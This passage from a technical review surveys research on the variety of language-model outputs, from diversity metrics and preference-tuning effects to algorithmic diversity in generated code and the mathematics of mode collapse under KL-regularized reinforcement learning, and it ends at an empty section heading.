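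In creative writing, the judges had little advantage, and embedding diversity did better than two of the three. Each category has only 15 pairs, so the differences within a category are uncertain. A correlation of 1.00 means that a judge matched the majority on all 15 yes-or-no verdicts.

### Naming the difference in the prompt

Jain and colleagues also used the taxonomy to get more varied answers. The model first classifies the request, then receives an instruction that names the difference to aim for. For a maths problem, the instruction is to reach the one correct answer by a different strategy each time. The model can write all its solutions in a single response, or write them one at a time with access to the earlier ones. In generic versions of both methods, the model receives only an instruction to give different responses.

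They tried this with five models on 344 prompts, taking five answers to each prompt. The table shows how many of Claude 4 Sonnet's five answers were functionally different, averaged over prompts and the three judges. Both prompting methods in the table produce answers one at a time.

| Kind of request | Repeated sampling at temperature 1 | Generic request for a different response | Request naming the difference |
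|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Several correct answers | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Random choice | 2.14 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Open-ended problem or design | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

A generic request was enough when the model had to name another country or number. On maths problems, it rarely produced a second strategy, while specifying that the strategy should differ produced about two and a half. Claude could evidently use other strategies that almost never appeared under repeated sampling. The effect was smaller for GPT-4o, which went only from 1.24 strategies to 1.31 with the same method.

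A model gets the right instruction only if it classifies the request correctly. The three commercial models agreed with the human classification 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Mistral 7B. Misclassification probably explains why, when any of several correct answers would do and Llama wrote all five answers in one response, it gave 4.94 different answers after a generic request but only 4.25 after the specific one.

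Mistral 7B had the most varied maths solutions. With repeated sampling at temperature 1, it averaged 4.44 different strategies in five solutions. But it also gave an average of 3.68 different final answers to questions with only one correct answer, so most of those final answers must have been wrong. The judge for maths problems compares strategies without checking results, so a failed strategy counts as much as a successful one.

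### Distinct answers that are worth having

Zhang and colleagues combine variety and quality in a single score. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix.

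The classifier compares each new answer with one member of every group found so far. If it finds no match, the answer starts a new group. Distinct_k is the number of groups among k answers. Classifier errors matter most when the answers vary little. For example, if the classifier wrongly separated one equivalent pair in five, with independent errors, ten equivalent answers would form about two groups on average.

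The combined score, utility_k, imagines a user who reads answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{n_1u_1 + p\,n_2u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The quality of answer i, $u_i$, runs from 1 to 10 and comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. Zhang and colleagues set p at 0.8 and k at 10. Ten copies of a perfect answer score 2.24. If the second answer is also perfect but different, and the other eight are repeats, the score rises to 4.03. If the new answer comes tenth instead, the score is 2.54, because few users would still be reading. Ten different answers of quality 2 score 2.

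The benchmark, published in 2025, covers 20 models on 1,100 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers in ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. The small model Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, but its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility, 4.63, with 5.66 distinct answers. The prompts include requests for poems, opinions, random choices and facts with several correct answers. The selection rules for the larger set exclude requests for code, and the hand-written set has no maths category, so the benchmark does not fill the gap on strategies left by Jain and colleagues.

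It does compare the models with people. Eight of the researchers answered each of the 100 hand-written prompts, and their answers varied more than most models' answers did under repeated sampling. When three of the models were given their earlier answers and asked for a different one, their answers were about as varied as the researchers'.

It is less clear whether a single user wants the variety of a group. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper, while the eight people each named a different car. Zhang and colleagues point out that each person would probably repeat their choice if asked again, and they leave open how much diversity users want. Under Jain and colleagues' taxonomy, the same question is a request for advice, which calls for different views.

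### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, ask what happens to variety when developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, leaves out answers that fail a quality test. In its simplest form, for K answers g to one prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{\big|\{S(g) : V(g)=1\}\big|}{K}$$

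where V(g) is 1 for a valid answer and S(g) is its meaning. Suppose a model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 do different things. It scores 8/32, or 0.25. If training raises the number of working programs to 28, but they do only 14 different things, the score rises to 0.44. The share of working programs that are distinct has meanwhile fallen from 100% to 50%.

The experiments on code used 108 open-ended tasks. Each task describes the input, such as lists of four real numbers, and leaves the choice of computation to the model. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input. Two valid programs have the same meaning if their outputs match on every test input. Two programs that sort a list by different algorithms therefore count as one, so the measure does not capture a programmer's choice of algorithm.

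The main comparisons use a pairwise version, the share of program pairs that differ. Two invalid programs never count as different, but the formula as printed counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 on this version and 0.03 on the simpler one. This rule could therefore account for some of an apparent gain in diversity.

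For creative writing, where answers are not simply valid or invalid, a language model rates the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The difference between two stories is then multiplied by both quality scores:

$$d(g,g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\big)$$

Two stories of quality 0.9 with a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32. Two stories of quality 0.5 score 0.20, even if their similarity is only 0.2.

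Shypula and colleagues compared Llama and Tülu models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning, which includes reinforcement learning, then trains it towards answers that people or a reward model rate highly. The table shows, in standard deviations, how models trained by reinforcement learning differed from those with supervised fine-tuning alone.

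| Measure | Code | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | +2.76 |
| Variety of wording | −1.20 | +3.60 |
| Variety of content, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |

In code, the models lost variety of wording and program structure but gained effective diversity. In creative writing, they gained variety of wording too, but their stories became more alike in concept and theme when diversity was measured without regard to quality. The generalisation that preference tuning narrows wording but preserves ideas therefore does not hold for stories.

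The preference-tuned models' gain in code came from producing more working programs. Among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates than the models with only supervised fine-tuning. With a preference-tuned model, a user who draws 32 programs and discards the broken ones ends up with more distinct programs, but a user who keeps drawing until ten programs work will find more repeats among those ten.

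In small experiments, Jain and colleagues also found no general collapse in functional diversity. It was maintained, and sometimes increased, after they preference-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO or with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

### A metaphor about time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, are more pessimistic about open-ended requests. They argue that each model repeats itself, that different models converge on the same ideas, and that people who keep reading such output may come to think more alike. Their best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models and plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions. The answers formed "just two primary clusters", a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

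A re-analysis in September 2026 disputes this description. It put the prompt to 15 models, again 50 times each, and used a language model to label the image in each answer. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and many rarer images made up the rest. The re-analysis also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared, from 43 of the more than 70 models in their full study. The river appeared in 90.2% of these, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. They contained 144 different images, or 78 after excluding one model that tended to reply with lists of ideas.

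The labels are good evidence against two clusters, because they come from the text and don't depend on the embeddings. A two-dimensional plot can also mislead, since in the re-analysis two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. Even with this correction, the answers are not varied. A river appears in 80.5% of them, so two drawn at random from the pool would both contain one about 65% of the time. The example may exaggerate the general problem, because within each model, time was the least varied of the twelve topics the re-analysis tested.

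The wider argument depends on what counts as a high similarity. Similarity here is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They compared this with answers to unrelated prompts, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Any two answers about time would be more similar than that, even if they used different images. The re-analysis therefore measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, identifying these pairs either from a language model's labels or by clustering the embeddings.

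| Pairs compared | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by clustering | 0.72 | 32% |
| All same-prompt pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | – | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Some of the original effect remains, because same-prompt pairs exceed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. However, the stricter comparison uses only model-written texts, so any style that models share when writing on the same topic could raise the similarity of answers with different ideas.

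Jiang and colleagues have shown that answers to the same prompt are often very close, sometimes word for word across models. For instance, two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. The re-analysis has shown that the two-cluster description is wrong and that the original comparison exaggerated the convergence. It does not establish whether models are less varied than the people whose writing they might replace, which is the question that matters for the argument. Time as a river is a very old human metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Neither side has collected human answers that would settle this. A small pilot for the re-analysis was abandoned on suspicion that most of the submissions came from language models. The eight people in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave more varied answers than most models, but they were a small group from one institution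 answering different prompts.

The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the 61.2% in the table was measured with that method on. They concluded that the solution has to come from training. According to the re-analysis, the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out other approaches. It tested five rewordings of the prompt on twelve topics, and all five increased the spread of the embeddings. The strongest, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised one measure of spread within each model by 66%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, and the labelling model could not classify many of the new answers.

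Those rewordings were requests for originality that didn't name a feature to vary. The larger gains that Jain and colleagues measured in creative writing came from naming features such as genre and point of view. Zhang and colleagues still think better training methods are needed, because special prompts are cumbersome and leave the model's answers to an ordinary prompt as uniform as before.

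## How many algorithms code models produce

Code is convenient for counting strategies because tests can establish which programs work, so only how they work remains to be determined. Shypula and colleagues compared only the outputs of programs, but *DivAlgo* compares the algorithms themselves. Jangra and Muresan, who published it in October 2026, used it to compare correct programs by 24 language models with programs that people had submitted to online programming contests.

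### Three levels of difference

Jangra and Muresan use a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label each program at three levels. The paradigm is the overall approach, such as simulation or dynamic programming. The technique is a more specific tool, such as keeping running totals, and the data structure is how the program stores its information. Their list has 13 paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures, and a program can have several labels at each level.

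The benchmark provides two human solutions to every problem and grades each pair by the broadest level at which the labels differ.

| Grade | What differs | Pairs among the 1,000 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Paradigm | 428 |
| Medium | Technique, within the same paradigm | 280 |
| Weak | Data structure only | 212 |
| Identical | No label | 80 |

Each level can serve as a descriptor. A student learning to solve problems may care only about the paradigm, while an engineer working with limited memory may care about the data structure.

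In the paper's main example, one solution is labelled simulation and array, and the other is labelled bitmasking, binary lifting and two-dimensional matrix. The paper doesn't name the problem, but an invented one can be solved in the same two ways. Four lamps stand in a ring, and at each step a fixed rule f determines the next pattern of lit lamps from the current one. The task is to find the pattern after 13 steps.

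The simulation keeps the four lamps in an array and applies the rule 13 times. The other solution writes each pattern s as a four-digit binary number, or bitmask, so 0101 means that the second and fourth lamps are lit. There are 16 such patterns. The program builds a table with one column for each pattern and one row for each power of two. If $J_k(s)$ is the pattern reached from s after $2^k$ steps, then

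$$J_0(s) = f(s), \qquad J_{k+1}(s) = J_k\big(J_k(s)\big)$$

because eight steps, for example, are four steps taken twice. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, three lookups give the answer. This is binary lifting, which USACO Guide's *Binary Jumping* illustrates with the same number, finding a 13th ancestor in a family tree by jumps of 8, 4 and 1.

For a billion steps, the simulation applies the rule a billion times, while the table needs 30 rows and at most 30 lookups. But every extra lamp doubles the number of columns in the table. With 40 lamps it would have about a trillion columns, and the simulation would be better unless the number of steps were enormous.

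### Choosing the human solutions

The problems come from CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with accepted solutions. Jangra and Muresan kept only C++ solutions, and only problems with at least 20 correct ones. The median problem had 185, and having language models compare every pair would have cost too much, so they first used two cheaper measures. One compares program dependence graphs, which show where one statement controls another or passes data to it. The other compares code embeddings. Under each measure, they started with the most central solution and repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen.

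They selected ten solutions using the graphs, six using the embeddings and five at random. Two language models then judged whether the algorithms in each of the three least similar pairs differed, and a third model broke ties.

The benchmark favours problems on which people have found at least two approaches, so it doesn't represent programming problems in general. The judges' decisions also don't always match the labels, since 80 of the test pairs passed as different but have the same labels at all three levels.

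### Fifty attempts at each problem

Each model generated 50 programs for each of the 1,000 test problems at temperature 0.8. Jangra and Muresan ran every program on 15 test cases, discarded the failures and calculated a Vendi score (an effective number of distinct items) for the correct programs.

Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, from about 27 programs per problem. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.84 from about 43 correct programs, and the lowest, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, averaged 2.43. The score tends to rise with the number of programs, so it is fairer to compare equal numbers of human and model programs. On that comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 4.18 and humans scored 13.29, so the model's score was 31% of the human score, which is the paper's headline figure.

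That percentage is a poor way to rank models. By the same measure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 38% of the human score and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 85%. But Qwen2.5-0.5B solved only 79 problems, and its comparison used about eight programs per problem, so few that the human score was only 3.59.

When Shypula and colleagues applied an embedding-based diversity measure to all programs, valid or not, an untuned base model scored highest of three Llama models, although very few of its programs were valid. Counting only correct programs keeps invalid ones from raising the score, but it can't distinguish a model that never writes another algorithm from one that writes it incorrectly.

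In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) told models they were computer science professors and asked them for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. GPT-5 attempted matrix exponentiation, a fast but intricate method, in four of five runs, and all five programs failed. Gemini 3 Flash used the simplest method and passed every time. A measure restricted to correct programs would not count GPT-5's attempts at the more unusual algorithm.

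### Asking for a different solution

Jangra and Muresan next tried to get more variety from three open models. They changed the temperature, used a prompting method called verbalized sampling, and made iterative requests, which showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for a fundamentally different approach.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, in which the user asks for several answers in one response, each with its probability. The paper provides a ready-made prompt for five answers, drawn either from the full distribution or only from answers with a probability below 0.10.

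They trace part of the loss of variety to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters gave higher marks for helpfulness to text that a base model considered more probable. In their mathematical model, training on such ratings sharpens the reference model's distribution over equally good answers:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

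If γ is 2, two equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.69 and 0.31, so a request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke. The most typical response to a request for a distribution is a list, which can contain varied jokes. In creative writing, asking for a distribution raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of a direct request.

In verbalized sampling, asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for a list, on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers per question, Llama 8B's coverage was 92.4% with the plain list and 93.8% with verbalized sampling. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 87.2%. *DivAlgo* has no plain-list condition, so we can't tell from its results whether the same is true for code.

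The table shows Vendi scores for the correct programs. The number in brackets is each score as a percentage of the human score on the same problems with the same number of programs.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 3.42 (26%) | 3.46 (32%) | 1.85 (19%) |
| Temperature 0.8 | 4.14 (31%) | 4.23 (39%) | 3.22 (37%) |
| Temperature 1.2 | 4.58 (35%) | 4.71 (44%) | 3.73 (45%) |
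| Verbalized sampling | 7.45 (57%) | 5.79 (69%) | 3.60 (45%) |
| Iterative requests | 8.83 (66%) | 6.18 (56%) | 4.16 (52%) |

The 69% for Gemma 4 E4B is inflated because verbalized sampling left fewer correct programs to compare, about 16 per problem instead of 22. For the larger Gemma model, Jangra and Muresan ran a stricter comparison on the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs from each side. In that comparison, iterative requests reached 70.5% of the human score, the best result in the paper.

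Iterative requests for variety lowered the pass rate of Phi-4, the weakest of the three models, from 31.4% under ordinary sampling to 24.0%, while Gemma 4 31B's fell only from 76.8% to 74.2%. At a temperature of 0.2, Phi-4 had its highest pass rate, 33.5%, but wrote two or more correct programs for only 538 problems, compared with 618 at 0.8.

Combining different models helped less than changing the prompt. A pool of ordinary samples from all 24 models scored 6.69, while a pool of the same size from the best single model scored 4.32. Pooling the varied outputs of the three open models scored 9.53, only 0.70 more than Gemma 4 31B alone with iterative requests, and took about three times the computation. This is probably partly because models tend to choose the same algorithms. They leaned towards whichever of the two human reference solutions was more popular among people, with a correlation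 of 0.695.

### Naming the algorithm

A user who knows which algorithm they want can ask for it. Jangra and Muresan tested this by giving models the labels of the two human solutions. For one problem, the prompt asked first for a greedy solution with prefix sums and a vector, and then for dynamic programming on a two-dimensional table.

They measured coverage, the share of problems for which each of the two human solutions shared a label with at least one correct program among ten attempts. The table gives coverage for Gemma 4 31B, in per cent. The figure for each level includes only problems whose two human solutions had no label in common at that level.

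| Human solutions differ in | Ordinary sampling | Verbalized sampling | Iterative requests | Named labels | Other human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 28.2 | 50.2 | 60.8 | 46.6 | 70.0 |
| Technique | 21.8 | 32.2 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 59.0 |
| Data structure | 10.0 | 17.8 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 79.6 |

The paper treats naming the label in the prompt as an upper bound on what models can reproduce, but iterative requests did better for paradigms and data structures. Naming the paradigm that a model used less often raised the share of programs matching it only from 15.4% to 34.7%. Naming the model's usual paradigm raised the share from 91.5% to 93.8%.

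Narula and colleagues had far more success. They named the algorithm in the prompt in 120 runs, covering three tasks and three models, and all 120 programs passed their tests. Their classifier's label matched the requested algorithm exactly for 73 programs, and for 118 when counting labels with the same meaning. GPT-5, which had failed at matrix exponentiation when playing the professor, succeeded in all five runs when the prompt asked for that method.

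The kind of request probably explains much of the difference. "Morris traversal" names a complete textbook algorithm, but a model asked for a "greedy" solution must still work out whether and how a greedy method can solve an unfamiliar contest problem. Errors in the automatic labels could also lower the measured match in *DivAlgo*.

Irrelevant details in a prompt can also affect which algorithm a model uses. Narula and colleagues added details such as team names and colour themes, and the share of programs using a given algorithm shifted by up to 26 percentage points on average within each kind of detail. The median shift was zero, so the effect was concentrated in some models and tasks. Each condition usually had only five runs, and taking the largest difference between conditions exaggerates random variation. Still, the details often reduced variety. On the Fibonacci task, one memory-saving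 method appeared in 35% of programs without an added detail and in 68% to 84% with one.

### What a score of 14 means

In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to group correct programs by algorithm. On their contest problems, the effective number of algorithms was between 2.1 and 2.8 for people and between 1.0 and 1.7 for models. People are ahead of models by both methods, but the counts are very different, so the human score of 14.27 doesn't mean that people used 14 algorithms per problem.

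The Vendi score differs because it adds up partial differences. Jangra and Muresan tried their similarity metric on pairs of Python programs that Zhang and Lu had written for *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026). It gave an average similarity of 0.87 to pairs that behave alike and 0.65 to pairs that reach the same result by different behaviour. A set of 25 programs that shared one algorithm would score 2.2 if every pair had a similarity of 0.87, and a set that used 25 algorithms would score only 5.5 if every pair had a similarity of 0.65. Similarities among C++ contest programs may be quite different, so these figures can't convert *DivAlgo*'s scores into counts. They do show why the scores are useful mainly for comparison.

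Comparisons also depend on sample size. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) shows that, with cosine similarity, a number of samples proportional to the embedding's length is enough for the score to settle. In its example, with embeddings of 768 numbers, the score had almost settled at 5,000 images. Scores from 25 or 50 programs would probably still rise with more samples.

The metric is an embedding model that Jangra and Muresan trained on 14,195 pairs labelled by language models. They tested it on 700 other pairs, comparing its results with the majority label from six models. Its AUC was 0.727, up from 0.686 before this training. This means it ranks a random pair labelled different as less similar than a random pair labelled similar about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

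The judges are also an inconsistent standard. In a preliminary test, they agreed fairly well on which pairs were more alike but used different thresholds for calling a pair "same" or "different". People disagree too. When Lee and colleagues asked computer science students whether they accepted automatic verdicts on pairs of programs, agreement between the students, corrected for chance, was 0.58 for pairs 100 to 500 edits apart and 0.25 for pairs further apart. The students disagreed, for example, on whether breadth-first and depth-first search were the same logic.

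Running the programs can give a clearer answer. Zhang and Lu's method compares the intermediate states that two programs pass through, and it separated the two kinds of Python pair by 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the *DivAlgo* metric. The method needs meaningful intermediate states, which many contest problems lack. Comparing the structure of the code is easier but less reliable. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues used a plagiarism detector in *Beyond pass@k* (2026) and found that reinforcement learning on correctness alone often made a model's programs cluster around repeated implementations. They caution that two programs with the same algorithm can differ in structure.

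The human programs for a problem come from many people with their own coding habits, so any sensitivity to style in the metric would raise the human score. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of open-ended writing, defends comparing one model with many people because users hear from many people but consult the same model. That is a good reason for the comparison if the question is what programmers will encounter, but it doesn't show that a model knows fewer algorithms than a single programmer does. Still, the number of authors probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the pool of 24 models scored less than half as high as the human solutions.

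The choice of models also limits the result. Thirteen of the 24 passed the tests on fewer than 10% of their attempts, and several date from 2023 or 2024. The only two proprietary models were from Google's faster, cheaper Flash range. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 served as judges but wrote no solutions. Iterative requests helped more capable models more, raising the size-matched score by 0.94 for Phi-4, 1.95 for Gemma 4 E4B and 4.69 for Gemma 4 31B. Zhang, Yu and colleagues likewise found that more capable models gained more from verbalized sampling. The ceiling of about 70% comes from one open model with 31 billion parameters, and a stronger model given the same prompt might well exceed it.

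## Why reward with a KL penalty narrows the output

The code models in *DivAlgo* could often write a second algorithm on request but rarely did so under ordinary sampling. Training may be part of the reason. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out which policy reinforcement learning would produce if it solved its objective perfectly. They conclude that this policy would often still show mode collapse, with its probability concentrated on one group of good answers at the expense of others, so better optimisation would not help.

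Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising reward alone collapses a language model's distribution, and that training with a KL penalty amounts to approximating a specific target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues build on this result by examining the shape of that target.

### The policy at the optimum

For a single prompt, training maximises the average reward R(y) minus the KL penalty:

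$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution G:

$$G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,G)$$

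Z does not depend on the policy, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which makes G the best policy. When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

So after ideal training, the odds between two answers equal their odds in the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends on β and the difference between their rewards.

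### Small gaps in reward

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two poems, and a reward model scores them 0.80 and 0.79. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the gap of 0.01 makes the first poem e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the second. The second poem practically disappears, although a gap that small could easily be an error in the reward model.

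A stronger penalty weakens the effect. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 1.28, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 12.

### Equal rewards

A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, so the exponential factor is 1 and the odds between any two correct answers are the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves the divisor problem half the time, and its correct answers use strategy A (factorising) 99 times as often as strategy B (listing pairs).

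| Policy | Correct by A | Correct by B | Wrong | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 99 to 1 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 72.4% | 0.7% | 26.9% | 99 to 1 |
| Optimum at β = 0.04 | 99% | 1% | Almost 0 | 99 to 1 |
| Optimum at β = 0.001 | 99% | 1% | Almost 0 | 99 to 1 |

Weakening the penalty removes the wrong answers, but B remains rare. A sample of 64 answers from the last policy would have a 47% chance of including B.

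Whether this counts as collapse is debatable. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which B lacks. But ideal training has not made the imbalance worse, since the effective number of strategies among correct answers is 1.06 both before and after. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* treats preserving the odds as an advantage of reinforcement learning, because the optimum of self-distillation can make them more uneven. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) deliberately aim for the reference distribution with the wrong answers filtered out, which G approaches as β goes to zero.

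The word "designed" in the title fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. In the maths runs of Yu and colleagues, a model trained with a verifier lost strategies that the reference model had. The optimum with equal rewards can't explain this kind of loss.

An entropy bonus does change the odds. If η is its strength, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

$$G(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{R(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

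When η equals β, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, so odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 10 to 1. The bonus flattens the odds among wrong answers in the same way.

### A bonus for rare good answers

A higher reward can make up for a low reference probability. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues used two good outcomes with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when the KL coefficient β is 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. Above that value, the outcome with the higher reference probability is more likely, and below it, the outcome with the higher reward is more likely.

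Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely. It counts an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold τ, and picks one good answer z as the anchor. Every other good answer y then needs a new reward $\bar R(y)$ that satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

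$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In each batch, the anchor is the good answer with the highest reference probability, so the other good answers receive a bonus for being less probable. If A and B each had a single wording, B's reward would rise from 1 to 1.0046 at β = 0.001, or to 1.18 at β = 0.04. The method needs no measure of how different two answers are.

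### Reversing the divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Forward KL swaps the two distributions, and it has a reputation for preserving variety because it becomes very large when the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. GX-Chen and colleagues find that a forward penalty leads to a different optimum,

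$$G_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. (The formula assumes that the reference model can produce at least one answer with the highest reward.) Two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. In the divisor example at β = 0.04, A still beats B by 99 to 1, but 2% of answers are now wrong, compared with about one in 70 billion under the usual penalty. So the forward penalty retains more errors without giving B a larger share of the correct answers.

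Kruszewski and colleagues nevertheless attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL. They trained models towards the filtered reference distribution using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. On theorem proving in the formal language Lean, settings near forward KL gave the best pass@256, while settings near reverse KL gave the best pass@1.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different objectives. GX-Chen and colleagues analysed a reward with a forward KL penalty added, and proved that the gradient of this objective is not in general the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. Kruszewski and colleagues minimise a divergence to the target itself. The direction of the KL divergence can also matter when training stops short of the optimum, as it usually does in practice.

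### What MARA achieved

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving only 1s or only 2s. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

The ordinary runs narrowed the output more than the theory predicts. Most settled on 1, which the original model produced more often, but some apparently settled on 2. With equal rewards, the optimum would have kept the original model's odds, so something in the training process must have pushed those runs away from it.

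The second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests, using a reward model for quality, and tested it on prompts from *NOVELTYBENCH*. The comparison includes RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO. A separate reward model scored the test answers.

| Model | Test reward | Distinct answers in ten | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
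| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors on the counts of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead over GRPO could be due to chance. The forward-KL version did better, though its embedding diversity was below that of the untrained model.

In the third experiment, a chemical language model wrote molecules as strings of text, and the reward combined predicted binding strength, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 different high-reward molecules on one task, and REINVENT, an established method, found 6,569. On a second task, MARA found 5,635 and REINVENT found 5,433. When one training setting was changed, MARA found fewer than REINVENT on the second task.

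A chemist may care more about how many structurally different kinds of molecule a method finds. On the first task, MARA found 59 molecules that lie far apart in structure and REINVENT found 67. On the second, MARA found 36 and REINVENT found 35. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA does not optimise for this kind of variety.

### How common answers pull ahead

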